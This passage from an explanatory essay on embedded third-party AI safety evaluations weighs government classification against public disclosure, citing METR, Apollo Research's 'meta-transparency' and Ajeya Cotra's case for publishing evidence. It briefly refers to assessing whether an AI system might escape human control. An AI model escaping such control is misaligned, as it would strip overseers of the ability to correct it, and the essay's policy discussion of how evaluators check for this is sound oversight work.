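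Classification would change the evaluators' position most. METR is allowed to say that Anthropic redacted something because Anthropic agreed to let it. If the government classified the results, METR's staff would need federal clearances to see them and federal permission to publish anything about them. They would also have to submit later writing on the subject for government review. An official who disliked an evaluator's conclusions could decline to clear that person for the next project.

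### What would have to stay public

People who run these programs don't present them as a replacement for public disclosure. Transluce writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight." Bommasani and colleagues also wanted both evaluators and published information.

Proponents say readers should know, at a minimum, who the evaluators are, what terms they accepted, what they concluded, and whether anything they couldn't see or publish affects that conclusion. Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the OpenAI pilot. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The public could judge that influence only if the company also had to disclose how it responded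 to the findings.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wants much more made public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control. An evaluator's verdict is therefore a judgment on an open scientific question, and other scientists need the evidence to tell whether it is sound. Publishing the evidence would also help rival companies copy safety methods that work, and would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but left out the code and prompts METR used, and she thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could.

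A government could meet the shorter list for a secret model without publishing test scores. It would have to admit that the model existed, name the people checking it, and let them say publicly if they were dissatisfied. Cotra's standard would also require it to publish much of the evidence. If the model's abilities were the secret, that evidence would show a rival how far ahead the United States was.
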